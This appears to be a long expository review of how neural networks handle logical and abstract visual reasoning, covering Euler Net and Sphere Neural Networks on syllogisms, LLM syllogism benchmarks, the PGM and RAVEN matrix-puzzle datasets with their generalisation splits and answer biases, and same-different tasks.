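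The paper describes two limitations, one in Euler Net's training table and one in the way networks recognise objects. Both point to weaknesses in Euler Net, but neither shows that learning from data must fail.

### What counts as symbolic-level reasoning

A program that checks syllogisms by explicit rules judges every one correctly if its rules are correct. Dong and colleagues want the same reliability from a neural network. They distinguish this reliability from accuracy, because a network can score 100% on a test and still get the next input wrong.

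*Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2025) turns this into a formal criterion. A network meets it if, for any consistent set of statements, it can build a matching arrangement of spheres within a fixed number of rounds. This rules out most networks by definition. A network that only outputs "valid" or "invalid" builds no arrangement, so it fails even if it judges every syllogism correctly. The rest of this section therefore uses the informal meaning of being right on every input because the rule is right.

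### Does the training table hide too much?

Euler Net's training table lists circle arrangements, not statements, and "some" and "some not" statements each fit three arrangements. A picture of circle X inside circle Y can therefore stand for "all X are Y" or "some X are Y", and the training data don't indicate which. Dong and colleagues conclude that data made from this table can't distinguish all 24 valid types of syllogism.

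That is true, but the table still contains almost everything needed to judge validity. Take "some X are Y, all Y are Z, so some X are Z". The first premise allows three drawings, and the table gives the possible relations of X to Z for each:

| Drawing of "some X are Y" | Possible relations of X to Z when Y is inside Z |
|---|---|
| X inside Y | inside |
| X contains Y | inside, contains, overlaps |
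| X overlaps Y | inside, overlaps |

X and Z are never apart, so "some X are Z" is true in every case and the syllogism is valid. "All X are Z" doesn't follow, because X may contain or overlap Z. Each premise allows at most three drawings, so no syllogism needs more than nine entries in the table.

The method misjudges one of the 256 syllogistic forms because Euler Net leaves out circles that coincide. The method would accept "all Y are X, all Z are Y, so some X are not Z", which fails only when all three sets are identical. Adding equality as a fifth relation fixes this.

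The first limitation thus comes from giving the network only one of the three possible drawings of a statement. Networks that receive sentences don't have this problem. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained mDeBERTa, a pretrained multilingual text network, to label syllogisms as valid or invalid. A rule-based program generated training examples from all 256 forms of syllogism, with ordinary nouns, meaningless symbols and varied phrasing.

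All six versions of their network scored 100% on the English test of SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition. On the test in 12 languages, the plain version scored 91.15% and the best two of nine versions scored 100%. These results show that a network can learn from examples to separate valid from invalid forms, which it couldn't do if the first limitation applied to learning in general. But the two tests had only about 190 arguments each, and accuracy was 89.06% on a multilingual test with irrelevant sentences mixed in, so the perfect scores don't prove that the network learned a perfect rule.

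### The half-circle experiment

The second limitation comes from a difference between recognition and deduction. A network that recognises objects has to fill in missing parts, such as the half of a cup hidden behind a book. Deduction can't do this, because a conclusion may not add anything to the premises. Euler Net learns recognition and deduction together, from pictures to conclusions, and Dong and colleagues argue that this gives its components contradictory targets.

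To demonstrate the problem, they first trained Euler Net to flag unintended inputs by outputting [0,0,0,0] whenever a picture contained only one circle. They continued training until accuracy on the task was 100%. They then tried a new kind of unintended input, in which one picture contained a green circle and a red semicircle, and the other a blue semicircle and a green circle.

In one example, the outputs were 0.0002, 0.9317, 0.0003 and 0. The second output stands for "blue contains red", so the network seems to have treated both semicircles as full circles. That output fell as the researchers shortened the arcs to 120°, 60° and 0°. In another example, the outputs were 0.0001, 0.0029, 0.0009 and 0.0002. Dong and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network detected only the green circle and not the semicircles. The output for "blue contains red" rose as they lengthened the arcs to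 240°, 300° and 360°.

The second result is hard to count as a failure, because the network correctly flagged the input as unintended, even if it did so for the wrong reason. The first result is an error only because the designers wanted semicircles rejected. Euler Net had no training examples showing that it should reject them, and a person might also read a semicircle as a circle with part of its outline missing. The paper reports that each outcome happens "sometimes", but doesn't give frequencies.

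The two targets don't have to conflict, either. A person can complete a partly hidden circle when reading a diagram and then reason strictly from the completed version. Training would be contradictory only if the same picture had two different correct answers. The designers can avoid this by choosing one answer for each arc length, with a rule such as "treat it as a circle if at least 300° of the outline is visible".

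### Does an endless supply of odd inputs guarantee errors?

If the researchers train Euler Net to reject semicircles, a 270° arc, halfway between a semicircle and a full circle, becomes a new unintended input. Training on that arc leaves another gap, and so on. Dong and colleagues conclude that training can never cover all unintended inputs, so the network will always be unreliable on some of them. Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2024) make a similar claim in a footnote in *Sphere Neural Networks for Rational Reasoning*.

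The conclusion doesn't follow, because one rule can cover infinitely many inputs. A cut-off at 300° sorts every possible arc, including those absent from training. More examples also narrow the range in which the cut-off can lie. Halving that range six times reduces it from 180° to 2.8°, which is about one pixel of outline on a circle with a radius of 20 pixels.

Odd inputs can differ in many other ways, such as containing ovals, dashed lines or a third circle, and no training set or test set will include every combination. If a network makes no errors on 8,000 randomly chosen problems, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.04% (roughly 3 divided by 8,000, at 95% confidence), and the test doesn't measure its accuracy on other kinds of problem. This limits what testing can prove about a network, but it doesn't show that the network has learned the wrong rule.

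Better evidence supports a more modest claim, that a network can fail to learn a rule it is able to represent. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, an early language network, on a restricted set of logic problems. Some setting of BERT's weights would simulate the reasoning perfectly. After training, BERT was nearly perfect on problems from the training distribution but failed on other distributions of the same problems. This is the underspecification problem again, and it leaves open whether different data or a different training method would succeed.

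### Softmax and early stopping

A language model chooses its next word with softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. From "all X are Y" and "all Y are Z", it follows that "all X are Z" and, if X has at least one member, that "some X are Z". Dong and colleagues point out that the two conclusions therefore can't both have probability 1.

A model that uses softmax can handle a syllogism with two valid conclusions. When it writes a conclusion, it can give each of the two a probability of 0.5 and still be right every time. When it judges validity, it answers a separate question about each conclusion, so "valid" competes only with "invalid". If "valid" has a score of 4 and "invalid" a score of −4, softmax gives "valid" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or about 99.97%, and the model can do this for both conclusions. Euler Net avoids the issue because its four outputs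 don't have to add up to 1.

The other argument is that training stops at 100% accuracy, so a network can't progress from high accuracy to symbolic-level reasoning. But training lowers the loss, which is usually still above zero when every answer is correct, so researchers can keep training or add harder examples. Even if they stop, the network may already have learned the correct rule. In the earlier line-width example, the network that traced outlines and the one that counted ink would both stop at 100%, but only the ink-counting network had learned a bad rule.

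### GPT-5 on all 256 forms

In January 2026, Dong and colleagues published a test of GPT-5, an OpenAI language model from August 2025. They gave it all 256 forms of syllogism as text, in four wordings. For each one, GPT-5 had to decide whether the three statements were satisfiable, meaning that all three could be true together, and if so, draw an Euler diagram.

| Wording | Example | Correct decisions out of 256 | Correct decisions with a wrong explanation |
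|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | all Greeks are humans | 255 (99.6%) | 16 |
| Double words | some Greeks_Mountain are not Humans_Tomato | 255 (99.6%) | 21 |
| Simple symbols | some S are P | 251 (98.0%) | 15 |
| Long random symbols | some X2asfi3f23 are aH21ü01qH | 256 (100%) | 25 |

The baseline for these scores is 90.6% rather than 50%, because a model that always answered "satisfiable" would score that much. A syllogism is valid exactly when its premises and the negation of its conclusion can't all be true. Negating the conclusion turns each of the 256 forms into another one on the list, so the 24 valid forms correspond to 24 unsatisfiable ones, and the other 232 are satisfiable. GPT-5 did much better than the baseline, but only 9.4 percentage points separate the baseline from a perfect score.

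The wrong explanations were incorrect diagrams. Dong and colleagues take them as a sign that GPT-5's decisions are unreliable even at 100% accuracy. The errors show that users shouldn't trust the diagrams, but if GPT-5 had based its decisions on them, more of the decisions would probably have been wrong too. It may have reached its decisions in another way and then drawn the diagrams badly. The test can't show whether GPT-5's rule is sound, because either a sound or an unsound rule could produce a correct answer with a faulty explanation.

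The same paper reports that GPT-5 did not give significantly fewer wrong explanations than the smaller GPT-5-nano. This is true for random symbols, where both models gave 25, but with ordinary words the number fell from 90 for GPT-5-nano to 16 for GPT-5.

*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence about GPT-5's decisions because its test is larger. It uses 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese, based on the 24 forms that are valid in traditional logic. Only 15 of these forms are valid in modern logic. The other nine are invalid because they assume that a set has members, as in "all unicorns are hairy animals, so some unicorns are hairy animals". GPT-5 accepted every example of the 15 forms and rejected every example of the nine.

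By the traditional standard, the same answers would score only 62.5%, so a test has to specify which standard it uses. Dong and colleagues did this in their earlier ChatGPT prompts by including the rule that "all X are Y" implies "some X are Y". The test by Zang and colleagues contains none of the 232 forms that are invalid by both standards, so it doesn't replace the test on all 256.

Other models in the same study were less consistent. In half of the English examples, the subject of the conclusion was something that exists, and in the other half it was not. Gemini 3 Pro followed modern logic on 99.0% of one half and traditional logic on 98.4% of the other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet followed modern logic on 92.5% of one half and 78.4% of the other.

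*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than GPT-5, judges whether syllogisms are valid. It scored 98.43% on the English competition test. Its errors included accepting believable conclusions that didn't follow and misjudging syllogisms with phrases such as "a number of". Repeated runs could produce different errors. One would expect these results from a model that is highly accurate but still depends somewhat on wording and content.

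### How Sphere Neural Networks work

Dong and colleagues propose Sphere Neural Networks as the alternative. An ordinary network represents a concept as a point, given by a list of numbers. A Sphere Neural Network adds a radius, which makes the concept a region that can contain or overlap others. The four kinds of statement then become relations between spheres, like the relations between circles in an Euler diagram.

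To judge an argument, the network looks for a counterexample, an arrangement in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Non-Zero Radius*, give this example: "some Greeks are rich, no philosophers are rich, so some Greeks are not philosophers". A counterexample would need the Greeks sphere to share some space with the rich sphere, the philosophers sphere to be apart from the rich sphere, and the Greeks sphere to be inside the philosophers sphere. The network tries to build it as follows:

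1. It starts with three identical spheres in the same place.
2. It fixes the philosophers sphere and moves the rich sphere away until the two are apart.
3. It moves the Greeks sphere inside the philosophers sphere.
4. It checks the remaining condition. The Greeks sphere is now apart from the rich sphere, so "some Greeks are rich" is false.

The attempt fails, and the network concludes that the argument is valid.

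Each movement reduces a loss that measures how far two spheres are from the required relation. For "X is inside Y", the loss is d + r − R, or 0 if that is negative, where d is the distance between the centres, r is the radius of X and R is the radius of Y. With d = 3, r = 1 and R = 2, the loss is 2. Moving X until d = 1 reduces the loss to 0. These steps follow a map of neighbouring relations, in which, for example, two separate spheres must partly overlap before one can be inside the other. The designers supply this map, so the network needs no training data.

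When a sphere has to satisfy two relations, the network moves it to improve one and immediately repairs the other if the movement breaks it. The network can still start from a bad arrangement. For example, "Some X are not Y" allows X and Y to overlap, but they must be apart if X is apart from Z and Y is inside Z. In such cases the network restarts with a different sphere fixed.

Dong and colleagues prove that the search always finds a counterexample if one exists, so a failed search is enough to show that there is none. Without such a proof, a failed search usually shows little, since a better one might succeed. They prove that for any three statements that can all be true together, the network builds a matching arrangement in one epoch (one run of the construction), with at most one restart. They also extend the proof to longer chains of premises.

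### What Sphere Neural Networks achieved

In experiments with 2 to 10,000 dimensions, the network identified all 24 valid forms and found a counterexample for each of the other 232. It was slow on a laptop, taking an average of 43.68 seconds for a valid form and 7.51 seconds for an invalid one.

The guarantee depends on starting with identical spheres. When Dong and colleagues used random starting positions instead, the network failed on "all M are S, all P are M, all S are P". These statements can all be true only if the three spheres coincide exactly, which small adjustments rarely achieve. The network therefore wrongly accepted "some S are not P" as following from the first two statements. Euler Net's table gets the same form of argument wrong because it lacks equality.

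A later version places circles on the surface of a sphere, where everything outside a circle is also a circle. This lets the network represent "not in jar A" and solve the grape problem. Dong and colleagues tested it on 16 further types of inference, each with one correct and three alternative conclusions. The network judged all 64 combinations correctly, 32 of them valid and 32 invalid.

With no time limit, the network also solved all 1,200 test problems, which had 3 to 12 terms. OpenAI's older gpt-4o scored between 89.17% and 95.83%, depending on the length of the chain, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored at most 80%. Only one problem in five was valid, so always answering "invalid" would also have scored 80%.

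Sphere Neural Networks can also check a language model's answers. In the 2025 study, feedback from one raised gpt-4o's accuracy from 82.42% to 84.76% and gpt-3.5-turbo's from 46.875% to 58.98%. The gains were limited partly because the language models sometimes ignored the feedback, as Dong and colleagues observed in a similar experiment.

### Statements are easier to read than pixels

Dong and colleagues write that building models this way completely eliminates the out-of-distribution problem in theory. That is fair for syllogisms written in the expected form. But a Sphere Neural Network receives "all X are Y" as a statement, while Euler Net must work out from pixels that one circle is inside another. The comparison therefore leaves out reading the diagram, which is probably where Euler Net failed, since its reasoning part made almost no mistakes in Wang's test with symbolic codes.

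A fairer comparison would have the same network read the pictures for both systems. If that network mistook an overlap drawn in thick lines for containment, the Sphere Neural Network would reason correctly from a false premise.

Muhamad and colleagues show the same division in text. They used Gemini 3 Flash only to rewrite each argument in a standard form, then judged its validity with fixed rules. This method scored 100% in English, and also in 12 languages when the model first put the logical words into English. When irrelevant sentences were added to the multilingual test, accuracy fell to 90.63%. The rules were the same, but the model sometimes picked an irrelevant sentence as a premise, so they were applied to the wrong argument.

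## Matrix puzzles with planned differences between training and test

Several of the Euler Net tests changed more than one thing at once, which made the failures hard to explain. In 2018, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind avoided this by building a large set of IQ-style puzzles with planned differences between training and test. Their network, WReN, solved 62.6% of new puzzles of the kind it had trained on. It solved 17.2% when the test puzzles used sizes and shades of grey outside the training range, not far above the 12.5% expected by chance.

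### Raven's matrices and the PGM dataset

The psychologist John Raven introduced Progressive Matrices in 1936 as an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of small pictures, called panels, with the bottom-right panel missing. The panels follow one or more patterns along the rows or columns, and the test-taker picks the missing panel from several candidates, usually eight. The test-taker isn't told the patterns, so they could justify any candidate. The right answer is normally the one with the simplest justification.

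Raven drew the puzzles by hand, but networks need far more of them. The dataset by Barrett and colleagues, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), comes in eight versions, each with 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. A program makes each puzzle in four steps:

1. It picks one to four triples, each made up of a relation, an object and an attribute. For example, [progression, shape, size] means that the shapes get larger from panel to panel.
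2. It chooses values that obey these relations.
3. It chooses values for all other attributes. These either stay the same across the grid or vary at random as distractors, as long as they don't form another pattern by accident.
4. It draws each panel as a greyscale image of 80 × 80 pixels.

There are five relations. In a progression, a value increases along the row or column. Under OR, the third panel contains whatever appears in at least one of the first two panels; under AND, whatever appears in both; and under XOR, whatever appears in exactly one. In a consistent union, every row or column uses the same set of three values, in any order.

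The objects are shapes and background lines. Shapes have a size, colour, number, position and type, such as circle or star, while lines have only a colour and a type. All colours are shades of grey. Some combinations make no sense, such as a progression of line types, which leaves 29 possible triples.

### A worked puzzle

The puzzle below combines [progression, shape, number] with [XOR, line, type], as one of the published examples does.

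| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 shape; vertical line | 2 shapes; vertical and horizontal lines | 3 shapes; horizontal line |
| **Row 2** | 3 shapes; diamond and horizontal line | 4 shapes; horizontal line | 5 shapes; diamond |
| **Row 3** | 2 shapes; vertical line and diamond | 3 shapes; diamond and horizontal line | ? |

The number of shapes goes up by one in each row, so the missing panel has four. In row 1, the vertical line is in both of the first two panels but not the third, while the horizontal line is in only one of the first two and is in the third. OR would have kept both lines, and AND would have kept only the vertical one, so the relation is XOR. In row 3, XOR removes the diamond and leaves the vertical and horizontal lines.

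A candidate with four shapes and a diamond would satisfy only the first rule. The shapes could also differ in type, size and shade from panel to panel, and the solver would have to ignore these differences.

In informal trials, people with a lot of practice could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions. Barrett and colleagues give no formal human score, because people take such tests without the training that networks get.

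The dataset has ten shape sizes and ten shades, although the printed examples use only four of each to keep them readable. Neighbouring shape positions are 20 pixels apart, so each size is probably only about 2 pixels larger than the last. These small differences seem to have made even familiar puzzles harder. On those with a single triple, WReN scored 80.1% when the rule concerned the number of shapes and 26.4% when it concerned their size. The mix of relations can explain little of this gap, because average accuracy for the five relations ranged only from 53.2% to 64.7%.

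### Eight ways to divide the puzzles

Each version of PGM has its own rule for what appears in training and what appears only in the test. Barrett and colleagues call these versions regimes.

| Regime | Difference between training and test | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None beyond new puzzles | None |
| Interpolation | Training uses every second size and shade, and the test uses those in between | Appearance |
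| Extrapolation | Training uses the lower half of the sizes and shades, and the test uses the upper half | Appearance |
| Held-out triple pairs | 40 of 400 pairs of triples appear together only in the test | Rule |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 4 of 20 pairs of attributes have rules at the same time only in the test | Rule |
| Held-out triples | 7 of 29 triples appear only in the test | Rule |
| Held-out line-type | Only the test has rules about the type of line | Rule |
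| Held-out shape-colour | Only the test has rules about the colour of shapes | Rule |

The 29 triples form 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs, but a puzzle can't have rules for both the number and the position of shapes. This excludes six pairs, leaving 400.

Interpolation and extrapolation count as appearance changes because a rule such as "each shape is darker than the last" applies to any shades. But these changes are harder for a network than a new line width in an Euler diagram, which it can ignore. Every puzzle in these two regimes has a rule about size or colour, so the network has to read the new values and compare them.

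The last two regimes are also demanding because they test an attribute that a network could ignore in training. When shape colour has no rule in training, it is either constant or random, but the test puzzles can't be solved without it. A network may fail because it can't apply a familiar relation to shape colour, or because its image reader no longer registers shape colour at all.

### How WReN scores an answer

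WReN stands for Wild Relation Network, after Mary Wild, who worked on the matrices with her husband John Raven. It gives each candidate k a score:

s_k = f( Σ g(y, z) )

The sum runs over all pairs of panels y and z from the eight given panels and candidate k. WReN computes the score as follows:

1. A small convolutional network turns each panel into a list of numbers and adds a label for the panel's position.
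2. A second network, g, takes two panels at a time and produces numbers that describe how they relate.
3. WReN adds up the results for all pairs, 81 if every ordered pair counts, and a third network, f, turns the total into one score.
4. WReN repeats this for all eight candidates, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The network uses the same weights to score every candidate, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a good answer looks like in each of the eight positions. On neutral puzzles, ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 42.0% when it received all 16 panels together, and a ResNet that scored each candidate separately reached 48.0%. WReN scored 62.6%, which suggests that comparing panels in pairs also helps.

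### What happened in each regime

The table gives WReN's results in per cent, using the validation score as the in-distribution accuracy. The last column gives the results for a ResNet-50 that received only the eight candidate answers, without the grid.

| Regime | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Gap | Answers only, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 0.4 | 22.4 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 14.6 | 18.4 |
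| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 | 22.0 | 15.0 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 11.6 |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 45.1 | 14.4 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 46.6 | 12.5 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across regimes, because the test sets may differ in difficulty. For example, WReN scored higher on the interpolation test (64.4%), which used unfamiliar values, than on the neutral test (62.6%), where nothing had changed. Interpolation puzzles are simpler because they use half as many sizes and shades. Extrapolation puzzles also use half as many, but interpolation takes every second value, so neighbouring values are twice as far apart and probably easier to distinguish. That may be why WReN's validation score is almost 10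 points higher on interpolation than on extrapolation.

The gap is a better measure because both scores come from the same trained network. It is still inexact because test puzzles can be harder than validation puzzles for reasons unrelated to the planned change. The difference between 52.1 and 46.6 points therefore doesn't prove that extrapolation is harder than a new rule about shape colour.

The answers-only network is a more realistic baseline than chance. It scored 22.4% on neutral puzzles, so the candidate answers alone contain some information about which one is correct. WReN did much better than this network on held-out pairs, so it could partly recombine familiar triples and had not just memorised whole combinations. On held-out line-type and held-out shape-colour, the two networks' scores were identical, so there is no sign that seeing the grid helped WReN. On extrapolation, WReN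 was 3.1 points ahead, a gap too large to be chance with 200,000 test puzzles but too small to be much use.

### Training the network to name the rules

Barrett and colleagues also trained WReN to predict a symbolic explanation along with each answer. The explanation is a code of 12 ones and zeros that marks which objects, attributes and relations the puzzle's rules involve. In the worked puzzle, the code would mark shape, line, number, type, progression and XOR. The loss becomes

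total loss = answer loss + β × explanation loss

with β = 10. Setting β to 0 gives the original training.

The code lists the relations, objects and attributes in the rules but not how they are combined, so "OR on shape colour and AND on shape size" has the same code as "AND on shape colour and OR on shape size".

The table gives results in per cent. The last two columns show the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after the change, calculated as (test − 12.5) / (validation − 12.5).

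| Regime | Validation with explanations | Test with explanations | Change in test score | Share kept without explanations | Share kept with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77.2 | 76.9 | +14.3 | 99 | 100 |
| Interpolation | 92.3 | 67.4 | +3.0 | 78 | 69 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 73.4 | 51.7 | +24.5 | 43 | 64 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 74.5 | 56.3 | +14.4 | 57 | 71 |
| Held-out triples | 80.0 | 20.1 | +1.1 | 13 | 11 |
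| Held-out line-type | 78.1 | 16.4 | +2.0 | 4 | 6 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 85.2 | 13.0 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Extrapolation | 93.6 | 15.5 | −1.7 | 8 | 4 |

Explanations helped most where the test recombined familiar triples. On held-out triple pairs, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 56.3%. Validation accuracy rose as well, so part of this gain came from better learning in general. On held-out attribute pairs, the gap between validation and test accuracy grew slightly, from 19.5 to 21.7 percentage points, although WReN kept a larger share of its above-chance accuracy on the test.

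On extrapolation, by contrast, the test score fell from 17.2% to 15.5%, even though the validation score rose from 69.3% to 93.6%. WReN had become much better at puzzles with small values, but the improvement did not carry over to puzzles with large ones.

On neutral puzzles, WReN answered 87.4% correctly when it had predicted the whole code correctly and 34.8% when it hadn't. Predicting the relation correctly made the most difference, with 86.8% of answers correct when it did and 32.1% when it didn't. A network that misreads the sizes in a panel will also tend to get the relation wrong, so these figures don't show that finding the relation is the main difficulty.

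### Later networks on the same puzzles

WReN's scores are now mainly of historical interest. By 2022, a network called MLRN had reached 98.0% on the neutral regime, but it scored 14.9% on extrapolation. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) surveyed 32 combinations of network and training method. Researchers had tested only nine of them in every regime, and 15 only in the neutral one. Much of the reported progress therefore doesn't show whether networks can solve puzzles that differ from those they were trained on, which PGM was meant to test.

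A newer comparison by Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, covers seven networks in all eight regimes:

| Regime | WReN in 2018, without explanations | Range of the seven later networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6 | 87.1 to 99.1 |
| Interpolation | 64.4 | 56.0 to 91.6 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2 | 38.4 to 93.7 |
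| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9 | 55.3 to 97.7 |
| Held-out triples | 19.0 | 20.4 to 48.8 |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4 | 14.1 to 30.1 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5 | 12.6 to 16.9 |
| Extrapolation | 17.2 | 19.2 to 39.3 |

The best networks now recombine familiar triples almost as well as they solve neutral puzzles. Progress on single new triples has been slower, and scores on held-out shape colour have hardly improved. No network leads on every test. PoNG, which Małkiński and Mańdziuk designed, has the top score on held-out triple pairs but reaches only 19.9% on extrapolation. The network with 39.3% on extrapolation has the lowest score on held-out triples.

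Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) also write, in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, that networks with near-perfect scores on familiar PGM puzzles fall to near chance on extrapolation and held-out attributes. This is a general remark about earlier research. Their own experiments used other tasks, including matrices with held-out shapes.

### Does extrapolation fail in the reading?

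Barrett and colleagues suggest that WReN may fail at extrapolation because it can't perceive values outside its training range. They note that interpolation and extrapolation puzzles have the same abstract structure, and that WReN handled interpolation.

A bad rule could also produce the same pattern. If the ten sizes are numbered from 1 to 10, extrapolation training uses only sizes 1 to 5, which allow just ten increasing sequences of three, such as 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 5. A network could memorise these ten sequences instead of learning what "increasing" means. It might then read sizes 6 to 10 perfectly and still fail, because no sequence of those sizes matches one it memorised. Interpolation is easier for such a network. After training on sizes 3 and 5, a network whose output changes gradually with size will probably treat size 4 much like them.

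Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would freeze the trained image reader and check whether a simple classifier can recover the large sizes and unfamiliar shades from its output. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the image reader has failed. The second would give the reasoning part the true values as numbers, much as Wang gave Euler Net's reasoning part symbolic codes. If it trained on values 1 to 5 and failed on 6 to 10, misread images could not be the cause.

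In *Learning to reason over visual objects*, Mondal, Webb and Cohen (2023) tested STSN, a network with an image reader that splits each panel into objects and a reasoning part that takes those objects as input. They trained the image reader to reproduce panels from both the neutral and the extrapolation training sets, which together covered the full range of sizes and shades. They trained the reasoning part only on the extrapolation puzzles. STSN scored 98.2% on the neutral test but only 20.4% on extrapolation, so training the image reader on the sizes and shades missing from the extrapolation training set was not enough to make the network extrapolate well.

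In *Slot Abstractors*, Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024) got better results with a related network. They trained its image reader on neutral puzzles and then froze it. They also changed its reasoning part to work mainly from the similarity between objects rather than from each object's features. The network scored 91.5% on neutral puzzles, 91.6% on interpolation and 39.3% on extrapolation.

Both readers had already seen the large values used in the test, so these two extrapolation scores aren't results under PGM's original conditions. For the same reason, though, the rise from 20.4% to 39.3% probably came from the new reasoning part. The evidence would be stronger if the networks differed only in that part and if the researchers had trained each one several times.

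*Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning With Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds* (2020) offers similar evidence. Its network, which combines an ordinary convolutional image reader with a new module for comparing panels, outperformed all earlier networks with published extrapolation results.

Misreading the puzzles may well contribute to the failure, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even with a reader trained on every value and a reasoning part built for comparison, accuracy on extrapolation puzzles was less than half the accuracy on neutral ones.

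### When the candidates give away the answer

The answers-only test exposed a much bigger problem in RAVEN, another set of matrix puzzles published in 2019. RAVEN has 70,000 puzzles in seven layouts, averaging 6.29 rules each, compared with 1.37 in PGM. A network called CoPINet scored 91.4% on RAVEN, above the human score of 84.4%. But a version that saw only the eight candidate answers scored 94.2%, as Małkiński and Mańdziuk report in their survey.

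This happened because RAVEN's program made the wrong answers in a way that usually left the correct answer with the most common attributes. Suppose the correct panel shows a large black square, and each wrong panel changes one feature, such as a small black square, a large grey square or a large black circle. Most candidates are then large, most are black and most are squares, so anyone can find the answer without looking at the grid by picking the most common size, colour and shape.

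An ordinary test set can't reveal this shortcut, because its candidates have the same bias. A test that changes the appearance or the rule may not reveal it either, because the vote still works when every panel gets a new colour or the grid follows a relation that was absent from training. A network that relied on the vote could pass both kinds of test and seem to generalise very well.

I-RAVEN corrects the candidate answers and keeps the grids unchanged. Roughly, its program starts with the correct panel and makes a copy with one attribute changed. It then copies both panels with a second attribute changed, and copies all four with a third changed. If the attributes are size, colour and shape, this gives eight candidates with two values of each attribute. Each value appears four times, so choosing the most common features doesn't reveal the answer. Researchers have used a later extension,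 I-RAVEN-X, to test large AI models.

| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, answers only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet, answers only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| CoPINet, whole puzzle | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| SCL, whole puzzle | 91.6% | 95.0% |

Without the bias, the answers-only networks fell to about chance level. CoPINet lost half its accuracy on whole puzzles, which suggests it had relied heavily on the vote. SCL did slightly better than before, so a high score on RAVEN didn't always depend on the shortcut. Another repaired version, RAVEN-FAIR, removed less of the bias, and an answers-only ResNet still scored 17.2% on it.

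Balanced answer candidates also affect how to interpret results on new rules. A-I-RAVEN is a version of I-RAVEN with planned differences between training and test, like those in PGM. An attribute that stays constant within each row in training follows another rule in the test. PoNG scored 95.9% on ordinary I-RAVEN, 80.3% when colour had a new rule, and 44.7% when both colour and size did.

Chance level is still 12.5%, but that is too low a baseline here. If three attributes distinguish the eight candidates, a network that ignores colour and gets the other two right can narrow the choice to two candidates and score 50%. If it ignores both colour and size, it can narrow the choice to four and score 25%. PoNG scores well above both figures, but by a much smaller margin than it does above 12.5%.

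## Judging whether two shapes are the same

In the same-different task, a network sees a picture of two shapes and has to decide whether they are identical. The task has only one rule, whereas a matrix puzzle can combine up to four. In 2023 Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on pairs of squiggles, and it then averaged 97.8% accuracy on three kinds of picture absent from its training. When they fine-tuned the same network on coloured shapes instead, it scored 50.0% on squiggles, which is chance level.

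### One rule for any pair of shapes

Two blue triangles are the same, as are two red circles, so sameness doesn't depend on any particular shape or color. In Quanta Magazine (2021), Matthew Ricci, who ran some of the early tests of convolutional networks on this task, called sameness "the simplest thing you can ask about an image" that doesn't concern its features. Researchers can therefore redraw the shapes in any style without changing the rule.

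Researchers have to define "same" because a mirror image or a larger copy could count as the same or different. In most of the experiments below, two shapes are the same if one is an exact copy of the other in a different place.

### Sameness is harder to learn than position

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), published in 2011, contains 23 problems. In each one, the solver sorts pictures of black outlines into those that obey a rule and those that don't. In Problem 1, the rule is that the two shapes are the same. In Problem 9, it is that the largest of three shapes lies between the other two.

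*Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) trained nine small convolutional networks on every problem, with a million training pictures per problem. The networks learned many of the spatial problems well, and network size made little difference. They did worse on the same-different problems, and on some of these even the best network barely beat chance. One was problem 20, in which one shape must be the mirror image of the other. People had needed about six examples to learn it, according to *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018).

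The 23 problems also differ in how many shapes they show and how these are arranged, and these differences might explain the split just as well as the rules do. Kim and colleagues therefore built a second test that uses the same pictures for both kinds of question. Each picture contains small square patterns of random pixels on a blank background. The network must decide either whether two patterns are identical or whether they are side by side rather than one above the other. For each setting, the researchers trained a network ten times on 20 million newly generated pictures.

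The networks learned the position question almost immediately in every run. On the sameness question, the result depended on how far apart the patterns could be. When the area containing them was more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs never did better than guessing. Enlarging the patterns from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels made no visible difference.

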